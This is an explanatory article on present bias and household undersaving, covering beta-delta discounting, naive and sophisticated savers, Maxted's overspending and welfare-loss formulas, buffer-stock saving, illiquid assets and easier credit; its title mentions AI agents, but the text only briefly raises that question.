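# Present bias and household undersaving, and whether AI agents would show the same shortfall

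## What are present bias and undersaving?

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond the ordinary preference for having good things sooner. People with present bias plan to be patient later but choose impatiently when the time comes. This particularly affects saving, which requires an immediate sacrifice for a later benefit. A household may plan to start saving in the spring, then put it off until summer when spring arrives. Economists use present bias to explain why many households hold little cash, carry expensive card debt and put off saving for retirement. Undersaving is the resulting shortfall, though its size depends on what one measures it against.

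Engineers also build discounting into many AI agents, which raises the question of whether an agent that discounts heavily would accumulate too little. The answer depends partly on whether the agent is impatient or inconsistent, a distinction economists first drew for people.

### Exponential discounting

Discounting a future benefit means counting it for less than the same benefit today. For much of the twentieth century, economists did this by multiplying utility, the satisfaction a person gets in a given period, by a factor δ for every period of delay. Utility t periods away is therefore multiplied by δ to the power t, with δ usually a little below 1. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this model to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. Ramsey already warned that the discounting applies to utility, not money. Somebody who can borrow and lend at an interest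 rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, however patient she is, because she can swap one for the other.

Under exponential discounting, a person never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) give a short proof in *Measuring Time Preferences*. Seen from date t, a unit of utility at a later date s has weight δ^(s − t), and a unit that arrives τ periods after s has weight δ^(s + τ − t). Dividing the second weight by the first gives δ^τ, which does not depend on t. She therefore makes the same trade-off between a certain Monday and the Tuesday after it whether she considers it a year ahead or on that Monday morning. If the weight on utility depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only form with this property.

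### The beta-delta function

The usual alternative adds a single parameter, β. Total utility as seen from today is

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is utility now, u₁ utility in the next period, and so on. If β equals 1, this is exponential discounting again. If β is below 1, everything that is not now takes an extra cut, once, and from there on the weights decline at the ordinary rate δ. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), called the function quasi-hyperbolic.

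Suppose β is 0.7, a period is one day, and δ is 1, so the person has no ordinary impatience. If she is offered 10 units of enjoyment today or 12 tomorrow, she takes the 10, because the 12 count for only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. If both rewards are moved back by 30 days, β shrinks them equally. The 10 now count for 7 and the 12 for 8.4, so she plans to wait for the 12. But once the 30 days have passed, the 10 are available immediately and count in full, while the 12 still count for 8.4, so she takes the 10. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency. When the time comes, the person wants something other than what she had planned, even though she has learned nothing new.

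An exponential discounter cannot reverse her preference this way. If she prefers 10 today to 12 tomorrow, then 10 > 12δ, where δ is her daily discount factor. Multiplying both sides by δ³⁰ preserves the inequality, so she also prefers 10 in 30 days to 12 in 31 days.

Experimenters often ask both questions on the same day. When a person takes the 10 now but plans to wait for the 12, they conclude that she will break her plan. Sarver (2024), in the lecture slides *Present-Biased Preferences*, shows that this conclusion also requires assuming that in thirty days she will judge an immediate offer just as she judges one today. He calls this assumption time invariance. Someone who is short of money this month but expects to be comfortable next month may well give the same pair of answers and then wait for the 12 as planned.

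### Impatience and inconsistency

A low δ and a β below 1 both lead to low saving. The table compares the person from the example with someone who has no present bias (β = 1) but a δ of only 0.8 a day.

| Offer | β = 0.7, δ = 1 | β = 1, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 today or 12 tomorrow | 10 against 8.4: takes the 10 | 10 against 9.6: takes the 10 |
| 10 in 30 days or 12 in 31, seen from today | 7 against 8.4: plans to wait | 0.0124 against 0.0119: plans to take the 10 |
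| The same offer once day 30 has come | 10 against 8.4: takes the 10 | 10 against 9.6: takes the 10 |

When the day comes, the impatient person and the present-biased person both take the smaller reward. The impatient person planned to do so, and although she may end up poor, she never wanted to save and has no broken resolution to regret. The present-biased person takes the smaller reward even though, looking ahead, she cared as much about day 31 as about day 30.

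The tiny numbers in the right-hand column suggest a second argument for β that does not depend on observing a reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, consider a man who cares 1 percent more about his utility today than tomorrow. If he is an exponential discounter, he must weight utility a year away by 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, and so care roughly forty times as much about now as about this time next year, which nobody does. Even a gap of 0.1 percent a day gives a weight of 0.69 for a year. That may seem plausible for the coming year, but the same weight must also apply between the seventh year from now and the eighth, where it is much less plausible. On this reasoning, any noticeable impatience from one day to the next is a sign of present bias. The argument is strong for utility but much weaker for money, since a tenant whose rent is due tonight will pay a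 lot to get cash today even without present bias.

### Naive and sophisticated people

The effects of present bias depend on whether people foresee it. Economists call a person naive if she believes she will have no present bias in the future. Offered 10 units in 30 days or 12 in 31, she expects to wait for the 12, takes no precautions, and is surprised on day 30 when she wants the 10. A sophisticated person foresees that she will take the 10. Today she values the 12 at 8.4 and the 10 at 7, so she would give up as much as 1.4 units of enjoyment now to have someone stop her from taking the 10. Economists call this arrangement commitment. A person who had no present bias, or did not know she had it, would see no reason to give up anything for such an arrangement.

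O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), find signs of both types in ordinary life. Christmas clubs, savings schemes that tie money up until the holidays, appeal to people who don't trust themselves to leave it alone. Smokers who keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow are evidently naive. Many people probably fall in between, knowing they have a self-control problem but underestimating it.

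The same paper shows that self-knowledge does not always help, using a model of a task that a person must do exactly once. If the task is unpleasant and its benefits come later, a naive person can postpone it repeatedly, each time believing she will do it tomorrow, and even a very small present bias can leave her much worse off. A sophisticated person foresees the repeated delay and does the task promptly. If the task is pleasant and waiting would make it better, the sophisticated person can do worse than the naive one. She knows she will give in near the end, which gives her less reason to wait until then, so she gives in a little earlier. She foresees that too, and may end up taking the reward at the start. Saving resembles both kinds of task, since filling in pension forms is immediately unpleasant and spending the money is immediately rewarding. But a household decides about saving every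 payday, so results for a one-off task carry over to it only as intuition.

### From Strotz to Laibson

Robert Strotz began the study of this subject in a 1955–56 article. He showed that people whose discounting is not exponential will want to restrict their own later choices. He used himself as an example, since he took his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest.

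The β and δ come from a 1968 model that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak built for a different problem, how much one generation saves for the next. In it, β stood for imperfect altruism, the extra discount that a generation applies to all its descendants relative to itself. They found that every generation would be better off if all of them saved somewhat more than each would choose on its own.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studying delay in animals found that the value of a reward drops steeply over the first stretch of waiting and slowly after that. A hyperbola fits this pattern better than an exponential curve. In its simplest form, the weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper early drop. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, studied the problem in pigeons and later brought together the evidence that people discount in a similar way.

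Laibson took the formula from Phelps and Pollak, replaced their generations with the successive selves of one person, and justified it with the evidence that Ainslie had surveyed. His 1997 paper applied it to households that can lock wealth away in illiquid assets such as houses and pensions. Two years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences". Ericson and Laibson prefer "present-focused" for the wider family of theories in which people favour the present, because calling the behaviour a "bias" assumes that it is a mistake.

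The main reason economists did not adopt the hyperbola is that its mathematics is harder. The beta-delta function departs from exponential discounting only in the step from now to the next period, so the familiar exponential methods still work beyond that step. The two curves also predict different behavior. Under a hyperbola with k = 0.5 a day, a person facing the same choice between 10 units and 12 a day later prefers the 12 as long as the 10 are more than three days away, and switches to the 10 when they are closer than that. Under the beta-delta function with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, she switches only on the day the 10 are available.

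By 2015 O'Donoghue and Rabin had come to think that the simpler quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, function also described people's psychology better, since nearly all of the bias is towards the present. They point to experiments in which even the earlier payment is delayed. Where these find little departure from exponential discounting, the result fits the beta-delta function but not a hyperbola. They admit that few studies compare the two functions directly. Sarver, however, mentions evidence of a bias towards the near future as well. Someone may prefer $100 in one week to $110 in five weeks, but prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26, which a beta-delta function with weekly periods cannot produce. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that the beta-delta function also has trouble explaining how people resist a temptation while focusing on it. It argues that the original hyperbola predicts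 such self-control in detail, but no longer gives a unique prediction of what a person will choose.

Part of this dispute is about how long "now" lasts, which Ericson and Laibson list as an open question. If a period is a month, a payment due in one week falls within the present, and Sarver's example is no longer a puzzle. The length of the period also affects β. Thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, can look like one very impatient monthly decision, so a value of β means little without the period it applies to.

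### Too little by what standard?

A household can have good reasons to save little, so judging that it saves too little requires a standard for how much it should save. Three such standards are common.

One yardstick for undersaving is how much households themselves say they should save. In a 1993 survey of American baby boomers, the economist Douglas Bernheim compared the share of income that people thought they should save for retirement with the share they were saving. The median gap was ten percentage points. *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model* (Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1997 survey in which 76 percent of respondents believed that they should be saving more for retirement. This yardstick is appealing because nobody imposes it on households from outside. But it is easy to tell an interviewer that one should save more, and Angeletos and colleagues call such questions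 ambiguous.

Another standard is the household's long-run preferences: what it would save if β were 1 and only δ remained. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour these preferences as the measure of welfare for present-biased people, and from here on undersaving means saving less than this standard. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, shows how the shortfall arises. If today's self could fix one saving rate for all later selves, β would multiply every term in the sum, because all those selves lie in the future. The choice would then depend only on δ. In his benchmark case, the household would bind its later selves to save 24.6 percent of income, but it saves only 13.3 percent if it cannot bind them. The gap resembles the one Bernheim found, but Laibson chose β = 0.6 to produce it, so the match is not independent evidence for that value.

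Economists have not agreed on why a person's long-run view should outrank what she wants today. An alternative is to call an outcome better only if she would prefer it at every date. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two approaches often lead to the same conclusion. They do in Laibson's benchmark, where even today's self gains from the higher saving rate if she and all her future selves keep to it. They lead to different conclusions when β is close to zero, because today's self loses too much by giving up consumption now.

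The remaining yardstick is a life-cycle benchmark, which compares what a household has with what it would need to save, given its income and family, to keep up its standard of living in retirement. Economists disagree about whether households fall short of this benchmark, and Ericson and Laibson list optimal saving for retirement as an open question. The choice of yardstick affects who counts as undersaving. The impatient person in the table, with β at 1 and a low δ, would be undersaving by the life-cycle benchmark but not by the long-run one.

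### How many households lack a cushion

Many Americans have little cash to fall back on. In an October 2025 survey reported in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 37 percent of adults said they would not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash, savings or a credit card that they pay off at the next statement. Some of them have the money but prefer to keep it for other bills. Thirty percent said the largest expense they could cover right now from savings alone was under $500. Thirty percent also said they could not get through three months without their main income by any means, including borrowing and selling things.

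None of this measures undersaving in the long-run sense, because a family with nothing left at the end of the month may be following its own preferences exactly. Income clearly matters, since only 21 percent of adults with family incomes below $25,000 have a rainy-day fund that would last three months, compared with 75 percent of those with $100,000 or more. But low income is a poor explanation for the quarter of the better-off group without such a fund, though some of them will have wealth in a house or a pension.

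## How does present bias make a household consume too much?

A present-biased household can end up without savings even though it planned to save. Suppose a household has 120 to last from January to March. It has no other income, earns no interest and has no ordinary impatience (δ = 1). Its utility each month is the logarithm of what it spends, so a 10 percent rise in spending adds the same utility at any level of spending.

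### Three months on 120

With log utility, a household divides its money in proportion to the weight it puts on each month. If β is 1, the months count equally and it spends 40 in each. If β is 0.5, January counts for 1 and the later months for 0.5 each, so the household spends 60 in January and plans to spend 30 in February and 30 in March. On 1 February it has 60 left, as planned. But February now counts for 1 and March for 0.5, so it spends 40 and leaves only 20 for March.

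| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased household | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Biased household's plan in January | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Biased household's actual spending | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Both households spend 120 in total, so consuming too much here means consuming too early. By the present-biased household's long-run preferences, spending 60, 40 and 20 is as good as spending 36.3 every month, or 109 in total. Its bad timing is equivalent to losing about 9 percent of its money. If it had kept to its January plan, the loss would still have been 5.5 percent. More than half of the loss therefore comes from early spending that it planned in January, and the rest from breaking that plan in February.

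### Saving as a game between selves

The household in the table is naive because it expects in January to stick to 30 and 30. A sophisticated household knows that it will not stick to such a plan. Economists since Strotz have analysed its problem as a game between the household's selves at different dates. Each self controls spending only in its own month but also cares about the later months.

The way to solve the game is to start at the end. In March the household spends whatever it has. In February it spends two thirds of what it has and leaves one third, because February has twice the weight of March. In January, it takes those fractions as given. If it spends c and leaves S, its utility is

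ln c + 0.5 ln(⅔S) + 0.5 ln(⅓S) = ln c + ln S + a constant.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the fractions ⅔ and ⅓ only change the constant and don't affect the choice. The household sets c equal to S and spends 60, as the naive household does. It would spend 60 even if it expected to waste nine tenths of the remainder in February.

A sophisticated household has less reason to save because it foresees that it will not divide the savings well, but more reason to save because it foresees being short in March. Which motive is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, σ, which measures how sharply the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The two motives cancel under log utility, where σ = 1. The next table gives solutions to the same three-month problem for other values of σ, with β still at 0.5.

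| σ | Naive household spends | Sophisticated household spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80, 32, 8 | 82.8, 29.8, 7.4 |
| 1 | 60, 40, 20 | 60, 40, 20 |
| 2 | 49.7, 41.2, 29.1 | 49.3, 41.4, 29.3 |

At σ = 2, self-knowledge reduces January spending by less than 1 percent. Angeletos and colleagues ran a far more detailed simulation, with 71 selves aged 20 to 90, uncertain income, credit cards and an illiquid asset. Naive and sophisticated households again made nearly identical choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that self-knowledge can matter a great deal for one-off tasks. It matters less for everyday spending, because foreseeing an overspend in February does not prevent it.

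This solution, called a Markov equilibrium, assumes that each self's choice depends only on how much money there is, not on how earlier selves behaved. It leaves out a household that keeps to a budget because it believes one lapse would end the budget for good. Such personal rules can also be equilibria of the game, and a household that follows one may save considerably more.

### What happens to a saved dollar

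Real households have uncertain incomes and cannot borrow freely, so their choices do not reduce to fixed fractions. Economists describe them instead with an Euler equation, a condition that holds when a household is indifferent between spending its last dollar now and saving it. For an unbiased household the condition is

u′(c₁) = R × E[δ × u′(c₂)],

where c₁ is spending now, c₂ is spending next period, u′ is the utility of one more dollar of spending, R is 1 plus the interest rate, and E is the average over everything that might happen to income. Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, derived the counterpart for a sophisticated household with present bias:

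u′(c₁) = R × E{[βδ × MPC + δ × (1 − MPC)] × u′(c₂)}.

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) here is the share of an extra dollar that the household will spend next period. The only change is that a weighted average of βδ and δ replaces δ.

The average comes from how the household will use an extra dollar saved in January. In February it will spend part of that dollar and carry the rest forward. In January, the household gives the part spent in February the usual weight of βδ. When February comes, it will be indifferent at the margin between spending a dollar and carrying it forward, even though it will then apply β to everything after February. In January it applies β to February and the later months alike, so relative to February spending, it values money carried forward 1/β times as much as it will in February. The part carried forward therefore has a weight of βδ times 1/β, which is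 δ.

The three-month example satisfies this equation. With log utility and no interest, next month's spending equals this month's times the weight. In February the MPC is two thirds, so the weight is 0.5 × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = ⅔, and spending falls from 60 in January to 40 in February. In March the MPC is 1, so the weight drops to 0.5 and spending falls from 40 to 20.

The household's patience therefore depends on what it will do with the money later. The table shows the size of this effect for β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and one-year periods. The last column gives the interest rate at which the household would keep its spending constant if its income were certain.

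| MPC next year | Weight on next year | Interest rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 102% |

When income is uncertain, households with little liquid wealth typically have the highest MPC. They therefore act most impatiently, even if their β and δ are the same as everyone else's. In an earlier version of the paper, Harris and Laibson (1999) give an example in which one consumer's effective discount rate ranges from 5 to 41 percent. Maxted (2023), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, contrasts this with models in which some people are born more patient than others and become wealthier as a result. Under present bias, wealth also affects how patiently people act. A household with no liquid savings thus has the weakest incentive to start saving, because it expects to spend most of whatever it puts aside.

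This pattern disappears if the MPC is the same at every level of wealth, as it is with log utility when no borrowing limit binds, a special case that Harris and Laibson (2003) mention in *Instantaneous Gratification*. Over a long horizon, a household with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 then spends about 2 percent of its total wealth each year, counting future earnings as wealth. An unbiased household with δ = 0.98 spends the same share, so nobody could tell the two apart by their spending. In a similar calculation with β = ⅔ and δ = 0.99, Laibson (2018), in his lecture slides *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, finds an interest rate of only 1.5 percent in an economy without growth. The rate is so low because a household that spends 1.5 percent of each extra dollar carries nearly all of it forward, and in the Euler equation β has little effect on that part. But even a small change in the discount rate can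 double yearly spending, from 1 percent of wealth to 2 percent.

### Erratic solutions

The Euler equation also explains a technical problem that held up this research for years. Suppose the January household has some cash, will receive an income of 10 in February and 10 in March, and cannot borrow. As before, β is 0.5 and utility is logarithmic. In February the household saves nothing for March unless it has more than 20 to spend. Below 20, its MPC is 1 and money saved in January has a weight of 0.5. Above 20, its MPC falls to two thirds and the weight rises to two thirds. Saving in January therefore becomes more attractive at the margin once the household has saved enough to cross the threshold.

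A sophisticated household therefore saves either clearly less than the threshold requires or clearly more. If it starts January with 44.1, it spends 36.1 and saves 8. If it starts with 44.2, it spends 32.1 and saves 12.1. An extra 0.1 in cash makes it cut its spending by 4, or 11 percent. Choukhmane (2022), in slides discussing Maxted's paper *Present Bias Unconstrained*, shows the same mechanism with graphs and then adds an earlier period. Seen from December, the jump in January's saving creates a jump in how well off the household expects to be, which distorts December's saving too.

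With more periods, the distortions can become implausible. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, solved a model with β = 0.5 and one-year periods. At some levels of wealth, finding one penny would make the household cut that year's consumption by roughly 40 percent. No one has observed people doing this, and few economists would believe a model that predicts it.

Researchers found several ways around the problem. Some assumed complete naivety, which removes the strategic motive because a naive household expects no conflict with its later selves. Some used only two periods, or added more uncertainty. Others set β closer to 1. In 1998 Laibson and his co-authors thought a β of about 0.6 was more realistic, but they used 0.85 because their computed solutions had problems at values below 0.8.

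Laibson and Maxted's remedy is to shorten the periods. When they solved the same model with annual, half-yearly and roughly two-week periods, the first two solutions were erratic and differed from each other. The two-week solution was smooth and almost identical to the one for continuous time, in which periods are vanishingly short. They consider periods of about two weeks or less safe. Periods this short also fit experiments suggesting that people experience "now" as lasting days at most.

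Shorter periods help because households constantly face small shocks, such as repairs and unexpected bills. Over a year, many of these shocks cancel out. If a year is cut into 25 periods, spending per period falls to a twenty-fifth, but the typical size of the shocks falls only to a fifth, so uncertainty relative to spending is five times as large. The January household in the example could no longer place itself just above the threshold of 20, because an unexpected bill might easily push it below. Laibson and Maxted stress that without the shocks, erratic solutions can persist however short the periods are.

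Continuous time can also remove an ambiguity in the model. In discrete time, the game can have several equilibria, and economists then can't say what behavior a given β implies. In their 2012 draft, Harris and Laibson let "now" end at a random moment and then shrank its expected length to zero, so that β reduces the weight on everything after the current instant. They proved that the resulting game has a single equilibrium when returns on wealth are risky.

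### How much more the household spends

Maxted used the continuous-time model to derive a simple formula for overspending. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025; the formulas and figures here follow the draft of May 2023, and the abstract of the published version, *Present Bias Unconstrained* (2025), describes the same method and the same main assumption. Let βE be the β that a household expects to have in future, which is 1 if it is fully naive and equal to β if it is sophisticated. Its consumption is

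(βE/β)^(1/σ) × σ/(σ − (1 − βE))

times that of an unbiased household with the same wealth and income. The formula requires σ to be greater than 1 − βE.

For a fully naive household, the second factor is 1 and the first is β^(−1/σ). The household believes it will act without present bias from the next moment on, so it expects the same future benefit from a saved dollar as an unbiased household would, but it multiplies that benefit by β. It therefore spends until the utility of one more dollar of spending, c^(−σ), falls to β times the level at which an unbiased household would stop, which makes c larger by a factor of β^(−1/σ). With β = 0.5 and σ = 2, that factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

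For a sophisticated household, the first factor is 1 and the second is 2/1.5, or 1.33. The Euler equation confirms this in a simple case. Suppose the household lives off wealth that earns no interest and spends a fixed share κ of it each year, so κ is its MPC. Its spending shrinks at the rate κ, so the utility of an extra dollar rises at the rate σκ. In continuous time, the Euler equation sets this rate equal to ρ + (1 − β)κ, where ρ is the ordinary discount rate (minus the logarithm of δ). Solving for κ gives ρ/(σ − (1 − β)). An unbiased household spends a share ρ/σ, so the biased household's share is σ/(σ − (1 − β)) times as large.

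| σ (with β = 0.5) | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.14 |

The two types again spend the same when σ is 1, as they did in the three-month example. There, the household spent only 1.5 times as much in January as an unbiased one, because January was a third of its life and took up much of its wealth. If the 120 had to last 300 periods instead of three, the multiple in the first period would be 1.99.

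The formula compares households with equal wealth, but a household that overspends gets poorer and eventually spends less than the unbiased one. In the example of the fortune, with a discount rate of 3 percent, the sophisticated household spends more than the unbiased one for the first 57 years.

The finding that cash-poor households act more impatiently is consistent with everyone with the same β overspending by the same 33 percent. Overspending by a third quickly drains small savings, and because spending is very sensitive to wealth when wealth is low, consumption then has to fall sharply. An observer who saw only the high spending followed by the sharp fall would infer a very high discount rate.

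Economists can learn little from a household's spending about whether it understands its own present bias. At σ = 2, a sophisticated household with β = 0.5 spends exactly as much as a fully naive one with β = 0.56. Maxted suggests looking instead at procrastination, the contracts people choose, or how well they keep to their budgets, since these depend more directly on how people expect themselves to behave.

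### The borrowing assumption

The formula assumes that σ is the same at all levels of consumption, that each self lives for only an instant, and that the household plays a Markov equilibrium. Its most important assumption is that borrowing limits never bind, so the household can always borrow a little more, though perhaps at a very high interest rate.

To prove the result for a sophisticated household with risky income, Maxted uses an imaginary twin from Harris and Laibson's earlier work. The twin has no present bias but gets less utility from the same consumption, which represents the harm the real household does to itself by overspending. If no borrowing limit ever binds, the twin's utility is the ordinary utility function on a different scale. Changing the scale does not change choices, so the twin behaves like any unbiased household, and Maxted can derive the biased household's spending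 from the twin's. If a limit does bind, the real household cannot overspend at that point, so the twin's utility is not reduced there and the simple relation no longer holds.

Maxted defends the assumption by pointing out that people who have used up their credit cards can still turn to a payday lender, a pawn shop or a loan shark. That is often true. But in a simple version of his model with steady income, the assumption also implies that a present-biased household with no savings will always take on some debt, however high the interest rate. He explains that a high annual rate is small over a short period. An annual rate of 25 percent may deter someone with a β of 0.8 who decides once a year, but for someone who decides every day it comes to 0.06 percent, which is trivial by comparison. Even an annual rate of 10,000 percent is under 1.3 percent a day. The amount borrowed may be tiny, but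 the prediction that such a household always borrows is hard to reconcile with people who keep to a rule of never borrowing from such lenders.

Choukhmane compares Maxted's results to the Modigliani–Miller theorem in corporate finance, which shows that a firm's mix of debt and shares does not affect its value under certain idealised conditions. Economists value that theorem largely because they can use it to identify which conditions must fail if the mix does matter. Similarly, if present bias affects households in ways that Maxted's model rules out, such as making them seek out illiquid assets, then borrowing limits must bind, lenders must adjust their terms to their customers, or households must follow non-Markov rules. Choukhmane adds that the result for arbitrary interest rates does not carry over to a simple discrete-time model.

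The formula is probably fairly accurate for a middle-class household with unused credit, but it is inaccurate for a family that has borrowed all it can from every lender it is willing to use, because that family cannot spend 41 percent more than an unbiased one in the same position. The Euler equation does not need the assumption that the household can still borrow.

### What overspending costs

Maxted measures the harm by asking what permanent tax on consumption would hurt a household as much as its own present bias does. Let α be 1 divided by the multiple from the spending formula. The equivalent tax is

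τ = 1 − [α^σ/(1 − σ + σα)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

For a fully naive household with β = 0.5 and σ = 2, α is 0.707. The term in square brackets is 0.5/0.414, or 1.207, and raising it to the power −1 gives 0.828. The household would be equally well off if it had perfect self-control but consumed 17.2 percent less forever. Maxted notes that this loss is at least ten times the usual estimates of the welfare loss from business cycles.

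The figure is very sensitive to β, as the same formula shows for other cases with σ = 2.

| β | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.2% | 11.1% |

The three-month household lost only 9 percent with β = 0.5 and log utility. In continuous time, the same preferences lead to a loss of 26 percent, because the household overspends at every moment over an unlimited horizon and not just in two months out of three. The loss depends only on β, βE and σ, so it is the same proportion of consumption for rich and poor households, whatever interest rates they face. This result also assumes that borrowing limits never bind. When they do bind, they restrict overspending and so reduce the loss somewhat.

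Shortening "now" also avoids the dispute over whether long-run preferences should outrank present ones, but only to the extent that "now" really is very short. In the three-month example, where "now" lasts a month, the January household would turn down an enforced even split of 40 a month, because by its own reckoning the split gives a utility of 7.38 and its actual spending gives 7.44. It wants restraint to begin in February. In continuous time, each self lives only for an instant, so it gives up almost nothing by accepting restraint at once, and all the selves agree that perfect self-control would be better.

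At σ = 2, the formula cannot measure the mistake of a fully naive household with a β of 0.25 or less. The household runs down its wealth so fast that its lifetime utility falls without limit, while at every moment it expects to start behaving well in the next. Maxted treats this as a bound on how naive a household in the model can be. The 17.2 percent figure is well inside that bound, but it assumes both full naivety and a β of 0.5 from an estimate that Laibson and co-authors made from household data. If β is 0.75, the same naive household's loss is six sevenths smaller.

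## Why would a household hold little cash but substantial housing or pension wealth?

At the end of 1994, American households owned domestic assets worth $28.5 trillion. By Laibson's count, more than two-thirds of this was hard to spend quickly, including $5.5 trillion in pension funds and life insurance and $4.5 trillion in houses. Many households are short only of cash, whereas a household that simply overspends should be short of every kind of wealth. Economists explain this by combining present bias with uncertain income, which gives a household a reason to keep cash, and with illiquid assets, which it cannot easily spend on impulse.

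### A cushion against bad months

Economists call the cash a household keeps in case its income falls a buffer stock. Suppose a household earns 40 this month. Next month it has a 90 percent chance of earning 40 again and a 10 percent chance of earning nothing. It cannot borrow, gets no interest, has logarithmic utility and has no ordinary impatience (δ = 1). It saves an amount s at which a dollar is worth as much saved as spent:

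1/(40 − s) = β × [0.9/(40 + s) + 0.1/s].

The table compares the household's saving with what it would save if next month's income were certain to be 36, the average of the risky income.

| β | Saving with a certain 36 | Saving with 40 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

If its income were certain, the household would save nothing with β at 0.5. The risk of a month without income leads it to save 3, because money would be so valuable in that month that the household keeps some even when it counts that value at half. Present bias therefore reduces the household's cushion but doesn't remove its motive to save. That motive may still be too weak to produce any saving if the bad month is not very bad. If the household could count on 10 in unemployment benefit, it would save 3.9 with β at 1 and nothing with β at 0.7 or 0.5.

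Over many months, a household with uncertain income tends towards a target cushion of cash, adding to it when it has less than the target and drawing it down when it has more. It stops adding once its spending has risen to match its income. A present-biased household spends more at any given level of wealth, so it reaches that point with less cash. It also rebuilds its cushion slowly after a bad month, because it acts most impatiently when its cash is low.

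### An asset that takes a period to sell

The buffer stock explains why a present-biased household keeps a little cash but not why it would own a house. Laibson offered an explanation in 1997, using a model without uncertainty. The household has a liquid account and an illiquid asset that pay the same return. It must arrange to sell the illiquid asset, or borrow against it, one period before it receives the money.

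Each period begins when the household receives its wages and gains access to its liquid savings, including interest. It then decides how much to spend, subject to the limit

c ≤ y + Rx,

where c is spending, y is wages, x is what it put in the liquid account last period, and R is 1 plus the interest rate. Finally, it divides its remaining wealth between the liquid account and the illiquid asset for the next period.

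In that last step, the household decides how much it will be able to spend next period and how much to keep for later. Both amounts will be spent in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out, and the household divides its wealth as patiently as its δ implies. When the next period comes, β applies again and the household spends every dollar it can reach. Its liquid account is therefore empty after each spending decision, as it planned when it divided its wealth.

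But the household cannot stop its next self from spending the wages that self earns. It would need a contract that forced it to save part of its next pay, and Laibson argues that such contracts rarely work. The next self would want to renegotiate, and American courts generally won't enforce a penalty for breaking the contract when the other party has lost nothing.

This is why consumption tracks income. In Laibson's example, wages alternate between 1 and 0.8 around a rising trend, β is 0.6, and the household has illiquid wealth of 3. In good years it spends its whole wage. In bad years it adds some of the return on its wealth and spends about 0.92. Consumption changes by about 0.4 percent for every 1 percent change in income, even though the household is wealthy and knows exactly what it will earn. If it saved a dollar from a good year for a bad one, the dollar would be worth 1/0.92, or 1.09,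 to an unbiased household, which would gladly save it. With β at 0.6 it is worth only 0.65. (These figures leave out interest, growth and ordinary discounting, which roughly cancel.)

The model also explains why people might spend a bonus at once but hardly react when their shares rise in value. The economist Richard Thaler had attributed this pattern to separate mental accounts, but Laibson's model produces it without them. The household would spend all of a small addition to its liquid savings but none of a small gain on its illiquid asset in the period when the gain occurs, because it cannot yet access that gain.

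Laibson acknowledged that his model cannot explain how the household became wealthy, since it always spends at least its wages. He suggested that people build up wealth largely through payments they commit to once, such as mortgage instalments and pension contributions. The model also doesn't predict that most people have money left in the bank after shopping, which he thought could be explained by a need for emergency cash. He noted, too, that his solution requires fairly steady wages. With log utility and interest that just offsets ordinary discounting, the highest wage can be at most 1/β times the lowest, or 1.5 times if β is two thirds. With larger swings, even a present-biased household might save in good years.

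### Does easier credit reduce saving?

In this model, β does not affect the economy's long-run capital stock because it cancels when the household divides its wealth. A δ of 0.98 gives capital worth three times annual output whether β is 1 or 0.2. Laibson then considered households that could borrow instantly against their illiquid assets. Their spending limit would rise to include those assets, so they could spend any of their wealth immediately, and β would again affect the capital stock.

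| β | Capital relative to output, before | After instant credit | Payment needed to accept the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 29.5% |

The last column gives the one-off payment, as a share of a year's output, that a household would need to accept instant credit. The household would rather not have the credit because its later selves will use it. The calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to borrow in an emergency.

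Laibson suggested that this had already happened in the United States. The share of families with a credit card from a third party, such as a bank, rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989. Personal saving fell from an average of 7.3 percent of disposable income in 1946–84 to 5.3 percent in 1985–94. National wealth fell from an average of 3.2 times annual output to 2.8 times in 1994.

The coincidence in timing is weak evidence that credit caused the fall in wealth. Laibson noted that during the 1980s households also received more of the nation's income as cash, which could have raised spending too. The fall seems too large and too quick for credit to be the main cause. With β at 0.6, the model predicts that the ratio would fall by 0.3 only after the economy has fully adjusted, which would normally take decades. The measured ratio fell by 0.4 in much less time.

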